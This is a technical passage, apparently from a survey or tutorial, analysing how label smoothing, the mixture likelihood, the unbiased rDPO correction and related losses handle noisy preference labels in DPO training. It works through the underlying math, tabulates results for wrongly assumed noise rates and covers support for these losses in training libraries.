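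IPO and label smoothing both limit the margin, but IPO gives much more influence to labels that the model confidently contradicts, which may well be wrong. IPO's gradient grows in proportion to the distance from its target margin, so it is seven times as large at a margin of −3 as at 0. With smoothing at 0.1, the gradient is only about twice as large at −3 as at 0.

### Why smoothing doesn't undo the noise

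Suppose people prefer one kind of response 90% of the time, and a random 20% of the labels are then reversed. The preferred kind wins in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the recorded pairs. If a developer tries to correct for this by setting ε′ = 0.2 to match the known noise rate, smoothing mixes the two orders again in the same proportions, and the model learns a preference of 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 64.4%, further from the original 90%.

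Each step multiplies the preference's distance from one half by 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. The table gives the learned preference for three true values, with the matching margin in brackets:

| True preference | With 20% wrong labels | With smoothing at 0.2 as well |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (0.41) | 56.0% (0.24) | 53.6% (0.14) |
| 90% (2.20) | 74.0% (1.05) | 64.4% (0.59) |
| 99% (4.60) | 79.4% (1.35) | 67.6% (0.74) |

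As long as the noise rate and the smoothing value are both below one half, the model still ranks the response people prefer higher, but it underestimates how strongly they prefer it. Liang and colleagues show that smoothing at ε′ on data with noise rate ε has the same average effect as ordinary DPO at a noise rate of ε + ε′ − 2εε′. In this example that is 32%, so smoothing acts like more noise instead of correcting it. *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?* makes the same point about classifiers in general, for which smoothing is equivalent to adding symmetric noise to the labels.

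The last two columns also suggest that, for a model that has learned these average preferences, a stronger penalty for drifting would have nearly the same effect as smoothing. Smoothing divides all three noisy margins by roughly the same factor, between 1.7 and 1.8. Since m is β times the change in the log-ratio, raising β from 0.1 to about 0.175 would reduce that change by a similar amount without smoothing.

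How well cDPO suits a dataset depends on whether the model memorizes individual pairs or generalizes across them, and a language model probably does some of both. The usual intuition for cDPO is that if 10% of labels are wrong, the model should be 90% confident in each label. This is right for a pair that the model memorizes in isolation. If the true preference is certain, ordinary DPO drives the model's confidence toward 100%, and smoothing at 0.1 stops it at the correct 90%. But if the model learns a pattern from thousands of similar pairs, 10% of which are mislabeled, it reaches 90% without smoothing, and smoothing lowers this to 82%.

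### The case for smoothing as a regularizer

Smoothing is useful even when few labels are wrong, because memorization is a real problem. The clearest example in the previous section was the strongest tenth of Wang and colleagues' pairs, where smoothing kept the reward model from fitting superficial patterns.

Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, explain the benefit as a trade between bias and variance. Suppose annotators choose the first of two responses with probability q. The push from one unsmoothed label is correct on average but varies a lot, because the label may go either way. Smoothing brings the two possible pushes closer together. This multiplies the variance by (1 − 2ε′)² and adds a bias of size ε′ · |1 − 2q|. The expected squared error is

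ε′² · (1 − 2q)² + (1 − 2ε′)² · q(1 − q),

which is lowest at ε′ = 2q(1 − q). At q = 0.9, the best smoothing value is 0.18, and it reduces the squared error from 0.090 to 0.058. At q = 0.5 the best value is 0.5, which makes the push independent of the label.

The calculation applies to a single label, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to extend to larger batches. Averaging over similar pairs reduces variance but not bias. With ten independent labels on pairs that push the model in the same direction, the best smoothing value at q = 0.9 falls from 0.18 to about 0.03. This favors light smoothing, or none, for patterns that occur often in the data. The probability q also includes any labeling errors, so even the best smoothing value only helps the model estimate the noisy preference more steadily.

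To test the idea, Huang and colleagues ran logistic regressions on artificial data, ranging from 20 parameters and 50 training examples to 500 parameters and 1,000 examples. They generated labels from known probabilities and added no mislabeling. Setting each example's smoothing value to the smaller of q and 1 − q gave a lower average test loss than no smoothing. This gave smoothing an advantage, since these values contain information about the true probabilities that the unsmoothed model didn't have and that real preference data don't provide.

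Research on ordinary classifiers is also fairly encouraging at moderate noise rates. Although smoothing acts like added noise, *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?* found it competitive with losses designed to correct for noise. *To Smooth or Not?* found that its advantage disappears when the noise rate is high. Results for preference data are more mixed. In Chowdhury and colleagues' trials, cDPO performed worse than ordinary DPO, but smoothing a reward model's labels before reinforcement learning helped.

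### Smoothing every pair or only the suspected ones

Smoothing every pair weakens preferences that nobody has reason to doubt. A developer with an ensemble of reward models can instead smooth only the pairs whose labels the ensemble rejects, as Wang and colleagues did in one of their runs. The other pairs keep full strength, but the suspected ones need a much larger smoothing value than the usual 0.1. At a margin of −3, even ε′ = 0.5 leaves a push of 0.45 toward the suspected label.

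Wang and colleagues found that smoothing reduced the damage from the lowest tenth of their pairs, but in that experiment they trained a reward model on those pairs alone. A model trained on mostly wrong labels learns to predict them, so its margins turn positive and smoothing can limit their size. When the same pairs make up a small part of a mostly correct dataset, many of their margins stay negative, and light smoothing barely affects them.

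The appropriate smoothing value for a suspected pair depends on the flag precision, the share of flagged pairs that are mislabeled. If the precision is 2/3 and the developer knows nothing else about a particular pair, its recorded order has a one-in-three chance of being correct. The matching smoothing value is then 2/3, and the best margin is −0.69, which favors the recorded loser.

Any smoothing value above one half is a soft flip in this sense. Smoothing at 0.8 gives the recorded order a weight of 0.2 and the opposite order a weight of 0.8, which is the same loss as flipping the pair and then smoothing at 0.2. This loss is lowest at a margin of −1.39. If the margin is at −3, the soft flip pushes it back up with a gradient of magnitude 0.15, whereas a full flip keeps pushing it down. A soft flip therefore limits how confident the model can become in the correction, which is useful when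 some flagged labels are right.

A graded version would also avoid having to choose a cutoff. GPT-4 agreed with 16.4% of the labels in Wang and colleagues' lowest validation group and 54.4% of those near zero. If GPT-4 were always right, the smoothing values for these two groups would be about 0.84 and 0.46. The developer could softly flip the worst pairs and give the middle ones a target near one half.

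### Different smoothing values for different pairs

Huang and colleagues vary the smoothing value with the model's confidence. Their method groups pairs by how far the predicted probability is from one half, then sets each group's smoothing value to the fraction of pairs whose predicted winner differs from the recorded one. For example, if the model is about 80% confident in a group of predictions and 30% of them differ from the labels, the group's smoothing value is 0.3. The method adds almost no computation because training already produces the predictions.

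The method isn't well suited to finding mislabeled pairs because it assigns the same smoothing value whether the model confidently agrees with a label or confidently contradicts it. Suppose labels contradict only 5% of the most confident predictions. A wrong label at a margin of −3 then gets a push of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, almost as much as in ordinary DPO. Huang and colleagues intend this because they want the model to learn fastest from confident labels that it gets wrong. The method also keeps every smoothing value below one half, so it never flips a pair.

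They tested it on language models with 7 and 15 billion parameters, using preference data from UltraFeedback and Orca. Its responses won more often than those from DPO with a fixed smoothing value, both in GPT-4's judgments and in scores from the reward model ArmoRM. ArmoRM is again a weak check because it was trained on UltraFeedback ratings. The starting value had little effect on the results.

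Some datasets record a probability for each pair instead of a single winner, for instance 0.7 when seven of ten judges prefer one response. cDPO can use this soft label p directly by setting ε′ to 1 − p. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) argues that this fits the recorded preferences accurately but can leave the language model's most likely responses with low reward. Its alternative multiplies the margin by 2p − 1 inside the DPO loss. At p = 0.55 and a margin of 2, cDPO's gradient lowers the margin with magnitude 0.33, while the alternative's gradient raises it with magnitude 0.045.

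The choice resembles the earlier one between a target of one half and a weight of zero. cDPO suits an ambiguous pair because it pulls the margin toward a small value, while the alternative suits an unreliable label because it nearly drops the pair. A soft label alone doesn't distinguish an ambiguous pair from an unreliable label.

*DPO-PRO* also varies the strength of regularization from pair to pair. It allows for uncertainty in the preference probabilities, which is equivalent to adding a penalty to DPO for overconfidence when the preference signal is weak. Smoothing with a fixed ε′, by contrast, applies the same penalty per unit of margin to every pair, however clear the preference. *RE-PO* addresses reliability more directly by estimating, during training, the probability that each recorded label is correct and reweighting the pair accordingly.

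## Loss functions that undo an assumed noise rate

Smoothing at the true noise rate turned a 90% preference into 64.4% in the example above. Two other losses use the same guess at the noise rate and recover the 90%. One uses the exact probability of the recorded label, and the other subtracts what wrong labels add to the loss on average. For now, the guess is assumed to be correct, so ε stands for both the true and the assumed noise rate.

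### The exact probability of a recorded label

The first section gave the probability of a recorded order when chance reverses labels at rate ε. The mixture likelihood uses the negative logarithm of that probability as its loss:

−log [(1 − ε) · σ(m) + ε · σ(−m)].

The probability in brackets lies between ε and 1 − ε. At ε = 0.2 the loss therefore stays between 0.22 and 1.61, whereas the DPO loss grows without limit as the model's probability for the label approaches zero.

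An early example in preference learning is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). They trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. They fitted the reward model assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random. A random answer is right half the time, so ε is 0.05, not 0.1.

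Christiano and colleagues made this adjustment because people make some mistakes however easy the comparison is. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person facing a true margin of 10 would pick the worse clip about once in 22,000 comparisons, and people surely misclick more often than that. They list the adjustment among several they had found helpful in early experiments. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that they don't explain why they chose 10%, and instead fits the share of random answers to the data by cross-validation. Luo and colleagues trace the formula to J. B. Copas's 1988 work on regression with contaminated yes-or-no data.

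As noted earlier, the smoothed loss is an upper bound on this exact loss, because −log is a convex function:

−log [(1 − ε) · σ(m) + ε · σ(−m)] ≤ −(1 − ε) · log σ(m) − ε · log σ(−m).

Both losses are 0.69 at a margin of 0. At ε = 0.2 and a margin of 3, the exact loss is 0.26 and the smoothed loss, which is an upper bound on it, is 0.65. Reducing the margin slightly from 3 lowers the smoothed loss but raises the exact loss, even though lowering an upper bound often lowers the quantity it bounds.

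In the earlier example, a 20% noise rate reduced a 90% preference to 74% in the recorded pairs. If the model's preference is s, the mixture likelihood predicts a recorded share of 0.8s + 0.2(1 − s). This equals 74% when s = 0.9, so the model that best fits the noisy labels has the true preference of 90%.

### The unbiased correction

Chowdhury and colleagues wanted a loss that a developer can compute from noisy labels but that equals the ordinary DPO loss on average. Let L(m) = −log σ(m) be the DPO loss and U(m) the loss they were looking for. If the true order has margin m, the recorded order has margin m with probability 1 − ε and −m with probability ε. The new loss therefore has to satisfy

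(1 − ε) · U(m) + ε · U(−m) = L(m).

The same must hold if the other response is truly better:

(1 − ε) · U(−m) + ε · U(m) = L(−m).

These are two equations in two unknowns. Multiplying the first by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, removes U(−m) and leaves [(1 − ε)² − ε²] · U(m) on the left. The bracket equals 1 − 2ε, so

U(m) = [(1 − ε) · L(m) − ε · L(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

Substituting U into the first equation shows that it is unbiased. The coefficients of L(−m) are −ε(1 − ε) from correct labels and +ε(1 − ε) from wrong ones, so they cancel. The coefficients of L(m) sum to (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, which cancels the denominator and leaves L(m).

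At ε = 0.2, for example, U(m) = (4/3)L(m) − (1/3)L(−m). If the model favors the truly better response by a margin of 3, a correct label has a loss of −0.95 and a wrong label has a loss of 4.05. With 80% of labels correct and 20% wrong, the average loss is 0.049, which is the DPO loss at a margin of 3.

*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) extends this correction to classifiers with any number of classes. Its method, backward correction, multiplies the list of losses for each possible label by the inverse of the matrix of error rates. The mixture likelihood is instead a form of forward correction, which leaves the labels alone and applies the error rates to the model's predictions.

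For DPO the unbiased correction has a simpler form. Since L(−m) = L(m) + m,

U(m) = L(m) − ε · m / (1 − 2ε).

Smoothing adds ε · m to the DPO loss, where m is the margin, so it changes the loss in the opposite direction from the noise correction. *To Smooth or Not?* describes the same relationship for classifiers, where correcting a loss for symmetric noise amounts to smoothing with a negative rate. In DPO, correcting for ε = 0.2 is equivalent to smoothing with a rate of −1/3, which makes the target probability for the recorded order 4/3. No margin can reach that target, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

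Averaged over random label errors, the mixture likelihood doesn't equal the DPO loss, so Chowdhury and colleagues object that it is biased. This bias affects the value of the loss but doesn't make the learned preference wrong. In the example with 74% recorded wins, both losses have their minimum at exactly 90%.

### How hard each loss pushes

The derivative of the mixture likelihood gives an upward push on the margin of

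(1 − 2ε) / [1 + (1 − ε) · e^m + ε · e^(−m)].

The unbiased correction pushes with σ(−m) + ε / (1 − 2ε), which is DPO's push plus a constant. At ε = 0.2, the four losses push toward the recorded order as follows:

| Margin | DPO | Smoothed | Unbiased | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.998 | 0.798 | 1.331 | 0.007 |
| −3 | 0.953 | 0.753 | 1.286 | 0.119 |
| −1 | 0.731 | 0.531 | 1.064 | 0.326 |
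| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.833 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.069 | 0.602 | 0.185 |
| 3 | 0.047 | −0.153 | 0.381 | 0.035 |

Only the mixture likelihood nearly ignores a pair whose label the model strongly contradicts. At a margin of −3, its gradient is an eighth the size of DPO's, while the unbiased correction's gradient is about a third larger than DPO's. If the label is wrong, the unbiased correction therefore does more damage on that pair than uncorrected DPO.

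Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge this but answer that correct labels also push harder and outnumber the wrong ones. Take 100 similar pairs, 20 of them mislabeled, in which one kind of response is always better, and suppose the model favors that kind by a margin of 3. The 80 correct labels each push the margin up by 0.381, and the 20 wrong ones each push it down by 1.286. The net push is +4.7, the same as DPO would give on 100 clean labels. DPO on the noisy labels would give −15.3 and pull the margin back down. The cancellation works only if the model treats the 100 pairs alike, so it doesn't help with a mislabeled pair that resembles nothing else in the data.

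The mixture likelihood has a different weakness, because it also gives little weight to correct labels that the model gets badly wrong. When DPO training begins, the language model is identical to the reference, so every margin is 0 and every pair gets the same push of 0.3. The push peaks at 1/3 when the margin is −0.69 and weakens below that. If early training drives a correctly labeled pair's margin far below −0.69, the pair's own label has less and less effect in raising it again. The unbiased correction avoids this problem because it only adds a linear term to the DPO loss, which therefore stays convex in the margin.

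*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* proposes another loss, Hölder-DPO, that reduces the influence of labels the model strongly contradicts. Its gradient includes an extra factor σ(m)^γ, with γ a positive constant, that goes to 0 as the margin m becomes very negative. The paper presents Hölder-DPO as the first method with a proof of this property. But judging by the push alone, the much older mixture likelihood behaves the same way. When the margin is far below zero, the mixture likelihood's push at ε = 0.2 is about 3e^m, so it shrinks by a factor of about 20 each time the margin falls by 3.

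### The mixture likelihood as a reweighted correction

The table makes the mixture likelihood look as if it singles out suspicious pairs. Compared with the unbiased correction, it doesn't. Write P(m) for the probability inside the mixture likelihood, (1 − ε) · σ(m) + ε · σ(−m). A little algebra turns the unbiased push into P(−m) / (1 − 2ε), and the mixture push is this same quantity multiplied by

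(1 − 2ε)² · σ(m) · σ(−m) / [P(m) · P(−m)].

This factor is the same for m and −m, so it depends only on the size of the margin. At ε = 0.2 it is 0.36 at a margin of 0, 0.31 at ±1 and 0.09 at ±3. The mixture likelihood is therefore the unbiased correction with less weight on every pair the model is confident about, whether or not the model agrees with the label.

This weighting has a good statistical justification. If the model is confident and the noise model is right, a label that contradicts the model's prediction is probably an error and one that agrees was already expected, so neither is very informative. Maximum likelihood gives more weight to informative labels, and in large samples it makes the best use of the data as long as its assumptions hold. The unbiased correction is right on average but gives noisy labels too much influence. With 20% noise and a margin of 3, the standard deviation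 of its loss on one label is 2.0, about 40 times the average loss it is meant to estimate. With 40% noise, the standard deviation is 7.3.

Experience with classifiers is mostly consistent with this. *Label Noise* (2023) describes forward corrections as slightly weaker in theory, but easier to implement, more widely used, and generally slightly better in practice. In simulations by Luo and colleagues with random label errors, the mixture likelihood came a little closer to the true preferences than the unbiased correction. Those simulations used a linear model, which has little risk of memorizing individual pairs.

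### What the theorem guarantees

Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound on how much reward a language model loses by training on noisy labels with the unbiased correction. The proof needs several assumptions:

- Every label is reversed independently with the same probability ε, which is below 1/2 and known to the developer.
- True preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the best policy (the language model being trained) belongs to the class that the developer is searching.
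- The policy is log-linear. Its log-probability for a response is a weighted sum of fixed features plus a term that depends only on the prompt, as if one trained only the last layer of a network.
- The weights and features are bounded, so no margin can exceed a fixed size.
- The reference model's responses vary in every direction of the feature space. If they never differed in, say, politeness, no number of comparisons could reveal how much people value it.

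With d features and n pairs that cover the feature space well, the expected reward then falls short of the best possible by at most an amount of order

√κ / [γ · β · (1 − 2ε)] · √(d / n).

Here κ grows when the reference model covers the feature space poorly, and γ (unrelated to the exponent in Hölder-DPO) is the smallest slope that σ has anywhere in the permitted range of margins. Noise enters only through 1 − 2ε. Because the error shrinks with the square root of n, making up for noise takes 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs:

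| Noise rate | Bound on the error grows by | Data needed for the same bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.25 times | 1.6 times |
| 0.2 | 1.67 times | 2.8 times |
| 0.3 | 2.5 times | 6.25 times |
| 0.4 | 5 times | 25 times |

If 10,000 clean pairs were enough, the last row would require 250,000 pairs.

The factor arises because correcting for noise magnifies sampling error. Noise multiplies each preference's distance from one half by 1 − 2ε, so the correction divides by 1 − 2ε, which enlarges the sampling error as well. At ε = 0.2, matching the precision of clean labels takes 2.8 times as many labels when people like the two responses equally. The multiple is higher for one-sided comparisons, because noise also makes their labels more variable, and it reaches about 10 for a 95% preference. The table compares upper bounds, so the actual multiple for a particular dataset may be quite different.

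The bound also weakens quickly as the largest possible margin grows. If no margin exceeds 3, γ is 0.045, but if margins can reach 6, γ falls to 0.0025 and the bound on the error is 18 times as large. Chowdhury and colleagues extend part of the analysis to neural networks, but the bound then contains a term for the network's curvature that doesn't vanish however much data one collects.

### Why margins can still run off to infinity

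The assumption that weights and features are bounded is important because, on a single label, the unbiased loss has no minimum. With ε = 0.2, the loss is −10 at a margin of 30 and −100 at a margin of 300, and the push toward a larger margin never falls below 1/3. Ordinary DPO also favors ever larger margins on a label that the model can memorize, but its push at a margin of 10 is only 0.00005, so in practice the margin almost stops growing.

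What prevents this in a small model is that similar pairs share parameters, and their labels disagree. If a share f of the labels in a group of similar pairs favors one kind of response, the unbiased loss is lowest when the model's preference for that kind is

(f − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

At f = 0.74 and ε = 0.2, this is 90%. At f = 0.85 it is 108%, which is impossible, so the margin grows without limit. Small groups of similar pairs often exceed 100% by chance. If one response is truly better in all of ten similar pairs and the noise rate is 20%, there is a 38% chance that nine or ten of the labels will agree. For a pair that the network memorizes separately, f is always 1. A large enough network can therefore lower the loss indefinitely by increasing every pair's margin in the recorded order, even when the pair is mislabeled.

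The same problem occurs with classifiers. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* notes that the corrected loss can be negative, and *SIGUA* (2018) warns that this leads to overfitting in flexible models such as deep networks. *SIGUA* builds on a non-negative version of the correction. The reasoning also applies to preference pairs, because the average unbiased loss is supposed to estimate an average DPO loss, which can't be negative. If the estimate falls clearly below zero on a large training set, the model is probably fitting the noise.

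The mixture likelihood doesn't stop memorization either, because it never pushes the model away from a recorded label. But its loss has a lower bound and its gradient shrinks at large margins, so training can't keep increasing the margins at a constant rate. *Label Noise* finds that forward corrections still overfit small noisy datasets and suggests keeping the training loss above the level implied by the noise. If the noise rate is 20% and every true preference is certain, a perfect model would have an average mixture loss of 0.50. A model that memorized every label could reach 0.22, so a training loss well below 0.50 is a sign of memorization.

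Changing the underlying loss can also remove the problem. The derivation of U works for any loss L, and Chowdhury and colleagues point out that it covers reward models, IPO and the hinge loss as well as DPO. For IPO's squared loss, (m − 1/2)², the correction comes to

m² + 1/4 − m / (1 − 2ε).

The corrected IPO loss has a minimum at m = 1 / [2(1 − 2ε)]. A 20% noise rate moves the target margin from 0.5 to 0.83, and the margin stays finite. The corrected DPO loss has no minimum because the logarithmic loss becomes flat at large margins, where even a small constant gradient determines which way the margin moves.

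With DPO, developers have to rely on short training, a low learning rate or some other restraint. Chowdhury and colleagues' test on movie reviews ran for 1,000 steps of 16 pairs each on a training set of 10,000 pairs. That is about 1.6 passes through the data, which gives the network less opportunity to memorize labels than many passes would.

### What training libraries offer

The unbiased correction is now easy to use. In Hugging Face's TRL, a widely used library for training language models on preferences, a developer sets `loss_type` to "robust" and `label_smoothing` to the assumed noise rate. EasyDeL, another open-source library, also lists "robust" among its losses. PyTorch's *DPOLoss* provides smoothing but not the unbiased correction.

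Using one parameter for both methods makes mistakes more likely. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* from 2024 uses label_smoothing for both conservative DPO and robust DPO, although the first weakens the push toward the labeled preference and the second strengthens it. EasyDeL describes the parameter as helping to prevent overconfidence, which is true for conservative DPO but the opposite of its effect in robust DPO. The parameter also defaults to 0, so a developer who selects "robust" without changing it gets ordinary DPO, with no correction for noise.

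PyTorch's loss has no setting for the mixture likelihood, but adding it takes little code. Computing σ(m) and σ(−m) first can cause rounding problems at extreme margins, so it is safer to work with logarithms:

loss = −log (e^a + e^b), where a = log(1 − ε) + log σ(m) and b = log ε + log σ(−m).

Standard log-sum-exp functions evaluate this accurately. The formula requires ε > 0 because log 0 is undefined. When ε = 0, the developer can use the DPO loss.

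## The effect of assuming the wrong noise rate

The unbiased correction and the mixture likelihood both recover the true preference if the developer knows the noise rate. But the developer has to guess, so the assumed rate ε′ usually differs from the true rate ε. For the unbiased correction, guessing too high is more dangerous than guessing too low, because it can make the model's margins grow without limit. Evidence on real noise rates is weak, so large errors in either direction are easy to make.

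### What each loss learns from a wrong guess

Suppose people prefer one kind of response with probability p. After random label errors, that kind wins in a share

q = (1 − 2ε) · p + ε

of the recorded pairs. Liang and colleagues prove that ordinary DPO learns this q instead of p. With the unbiased correction, the average loss over the same pairs is

[(q − ε′) · L(m) + (1 − q − ε′) · L(−m)] / (1 − 2ε′),

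where L is the DPO loss and m is the margin in favor of the preferred kind. After the division, the weights on L(m) and L(−m) add up to 1. This is therefore the DPO loss for a dataset in which the preferred kind wins with probability

s = (q − ε′) / (1 − 2ε′),

and s is what the model learns. Substituting q gives

s − 1/2 = (p − 1/2) · (1 − 2ε) / (1 − 2ε′).

Label errors move the preference probability toward one half, and the correction moves it back. If the assumed noise rate ε′ is too low, the correction only partly undoes the effect of the errors, and if ε′ is too high, the model becomes more certain than people are.

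Take a 90% preference and a true noise rate of 20%, so that q is 74%. The third column below gives the average DPO loss that the resulting model would have on new, correct labels:

| Assumed rate | Learned with the unbiased correction | Loss on correct labels | Learned with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 0.41 | 74% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 0.36 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 0.33 | 64% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 0.41 | 62% |
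| 0.3 | 110% | grows without limit | 60% |

Assuming a noise rate of 0.1 gives about half the benefit of the full correction. Assuming 0.25, which is only 0.05 too high, is as bad as making no correction. At an assumed rate of 0.3, the net push on the margin, s − σ(m), never falls below 0.10, so the margin keeps growing for as long as training continues. In DPO, the language model therefore keeps drifting further from the reference.

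The learned preference reaches 100% when ε′ equals 1 − q, the share of recorded labels that go against the majority. In terms of the true preference, margins run away whenever

p ≥ (1 − ε − ε′) / (1 − 2ε).

At a true rate of 0.2, assuming 0.21 pushes only preferences above 98% past 100% after correction, while assuming 0.4 does this to every preference above 67%. Both 0.2 and 0.4 lie within the range of noise levels that Liang and colleagues cite, so a developer could make this mistake while relying on published figures. The error is less harmful for close preferences. For example, assuming 0.3 instead of 0.2 turns a 60% preference into 65%.

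Collecting more data doesn't fix the error caused by assuming a wrong noise rate. In the row for 0.1, the model learns 80% instead of 90% however many pairs it sees. The sampling error of the learned preference is about 0.55/√n for n labels on similar pairs, so after about 30 labels it is smaller than the error from the wrong noise rate.

The mixture likelihood learns the same s as the unbiased correction as long as s is below 100%, so it has the same error at assumed rates of 0.1 and 0.25. At 0.3, the highest share of wins it can predict is 70%, but the data contain 74%, so its margin also keeps rising. However, the upward gradient shrinks quickly and is about 0.0005 at a margin of 5, compared with 0.107 for the unbiased correction. A short training run or a weak penalty on large margins would be enough to limit the margin's growth.

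Smoothing with an assumed noise rate below one half can't overshoot or reverse the order of the responses. A higher assumed rate only moves the learned preference closer to indifference. A developer who doesn't know the noise rate therefore risks a model whose preferences are too weak with smoothing, and an unstable model with the unbiased correction.

### When the average is right but the pairs differ

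A developer who knows the average noise rate can still be wrong about the rate for most of the pairs. Suppose half the pairs have a noise rate of 10% and the other half 30%, and the developer assumes the correct average of 20%. A true preference of 90% appears as 82% in the cleaner half, and the unbiased correction turns this into 103%. In the noisier half it appears as 66%, which the correction turns into 77%. Because the corrected preference in the cleaner half exceeds 100%, the margins there grow without limit, even though those labels needed less correction.

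Xu and colleagues tested a more extreme case. They calculated a flip probability for each pair from features such as response length and reversed the label whenever it exceeded 0.8. Pairs with similar features were therefore nearly all reversed or nearly all left alone, so a single noise rate could not describe either group. They trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on the UltraFeedback dataset and measured its accuracy on clean test pairs. With 10% to 30% of the labels reversed, robust DPO (rDPO), the DPO version of the unbiased correction, was more accurate than ordinary DPO. With 40% reversed, rDPO's accuracy was 47.7%, below DPO's 51.9% and slightly worse than guessing.

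The main paper doesn't give the rate that rDPO assumed, so part of the failure could come from a poor choice of ε′. But even the correct average of 0.4 would have been far too high for the pairs with their original labels and far too low for those with reversed labels.

### Estimating the rate from agreement

The best-known agreement figure is the 63% between Anthropic's researchers and their crowd workers. Turning it into a noise rate requires assumptions about both groups and about the pairs. If the two sides make independent errors at rates ε₁ and ε₂, and the true preference on every pair is p, they agree on a share A of the pairs, where

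2A − 1 = (2p − 1)² · (1 − 2ε₁) · (1 − 2ε₂).

For A = 0.63, the left side is 0.26. One equation can't determine three unknowns, and quite different values fit equally well. The last column gives the data multiplier 1 / (1 − 2ε)² from the bound by Chowdhury and colleagues:

| Assumption | Crowd workers' noise rate | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody errs, and every true preference is 75.5% | 0 | 1 times |
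| Both sides err equally often, and every true preference is 84% | 0.12 | 1.8 times |
| Both sides err equally often, and every true preference is certain | 0.25 | 3.8 times |
| Researchers never err, and every true preference is certain | 0.37 | 15 times |

The noise rate ε in the third row is the solution to (1 − 2ε)² = 0.26, and the rate in the fourth row, 0.37, is the solution to 1 − 2ε = 0.26. If a developer assumed 0.37 when the third row was correct, the margins would grow to infinity for every preference above 76%.

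Sampling error widens the range further. Because the 63% comes from only about 320 comparisons, the true agreement could easily be 58% or 68%. If both sides err equally often and preferences are certain, the noise rate is between 0.20 and 0.30. If the researchers never err, the noise rate is between 0.32 and 0.42, which multiplies the data requirement by about 7 to 40.

The formula is more useful for setting an upper limit on the noise rate. Since (2p − 1)² is at most 1, any closeness between the responses accounts for some of the disagreement, so errors account for less of it. Apart from sampling error, 0.25 is therefore the highest rate consistent with 63% agreement if both sides are equally reliable, and 0.37 is the highest if they aren't. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* repeats a report that over 25% of the feedback in Anthropic's dataset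 is inconsistent. Using 0.25 as the noise rate would treat all of that inconsistency as error, so that rate is probably too high.

These limits depend on errors being independent. If both sides make the same mistakes, the true rate could be higher than the formula allows.

### Tuning on noisy held-out pairs

Chowdhury and colleagues choose the noise rate ε′ by cross-validation. They train with several values and keep the one that does best on held-out pairs. The held-out labels also contain errors, but uniform errors don't change which of two models has the higher accuracy.

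Accuracy barely changes with ε′. It depends only on which response gets the higher score, and for a model that learns average preferences, every assumed rate below one half ranks the responses in the same order. In the first table, the learned preference ranges from 74% to 98% before it diverges, and all of these models would have the same accuracy. Differences in accuracy between assumed rates must come from side effects, such as how much the model memorizes or how stable its training is.

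The DPO loss on noisy held-out pairs changes with ε′, but it is lowest at the wrong value. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.57 when the model predicts the noisy share of 74%, while a model that has correctly learned the 90% preference has a loss of 0.68. Given enough data, a developer who chooses ε′ by this loss will always conclude that no correction is needed.

Scoring each model with its own corrected loss has the opposite fault, because the developer would always choose the highest noise rate on the list. The score falls from 0.57 at an assumed rate of 0 to 0.33 at 0.2 and 0.10 at 0.25, and at assumed rates above 0.26 it has no lower limit.

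The mixture likelihood doesn't solve the problem either. For any assumed rate up to 0.26, the model can fit a preference probability that reproduces the 74% exactly, so all these rates, including 0 and 0.2, give the same held-out loss.

To choose a rate for Anthropic's dataset, whose true noise rate is unknown, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large with rDPO at assumed rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The model trained at 0.1 was the most accurate on part of the test set. This could mean that the dataset has few wrong labels, but it could equally mean that higher values made training unstable, so it's weak evidence about the noise rate. They then used 0.1 for label smoothing in cDPO, which may have put cDPO at a disadvantage in their comparison because they had tuned that value for rDPO.

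A noise rate that gives good accuracy may not give good answers. When Luo and colleagues trained a language model on data with reversed labels, cDPO averaged higher accuracy than rDPO on clean test pairs, but its answers won less often.

### Clean labels and repeated labels

A small set of carefully checked pairs avoids these problems if the developer uses it correctly. Counting how often the original labels disagree with the checked ones overestimates the noise rate, because careful annotators also disagree with each other on close pairs. If the true preference on every pair is 84% and 10% of the original labels are wrong, a second annotator who makes no errors will still disagree with 31% of the labels, about three times the true noise rate.

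A better approach is to train with several assumed rates and compare the ordinary DPO loss on the checked pairs. In the first table, this loss is lowest at the true rate of 0.2. If one response in every pair were preferred 90% of the time, about 180 checked pairs would distinguish an assumed rate of 0.2 from 0.1 with reasonable confidence. Preferences closer to 50% require more pairs, and the developer has to train a model at each assumed rate.

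Counting the wrong labels on pairs whose answer is beyond dispute, such as a relevant reply against one that belongs to a different question, gives an estimate of the noise rate. With 200 such pairs and a true rate of 20%, the estimate would usually fall between 14% and 26%. Because a slight overestimate does so much harm, it would be safer to use the lower end of that range with the unbiased correction. Annotators may make fewer mistakes on obvious pairs than on difficult ones, in which case the estimate is too low for the rest of the data.

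Repeated labels help to compare annotators. Suppose annotators 1, 2 and 3 label the same pairs, and A₁₃ and A₂₃ are the shares on which annotator 3 agrees with each of the others. The true preferences and the third annotator's error rate cancel in the ratio

(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1) = (1 − 2ε₁) / (1 − 2ε₂).

If annotator 3 agrees with annotator 1 on 75% of the pairs and with annotator 2 on 65%, the ratio is 0.5/0.3, so annotator 1 is clearly more reliable. The developer could then use a separate noise rate for each annotator, as Crowd-BT, a ranking method from 2013, does. But the ratio doesn't give the absolute rates. Annotator 1 might have made no mistakes on close pairs.

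### When the data can reveal the rate at all

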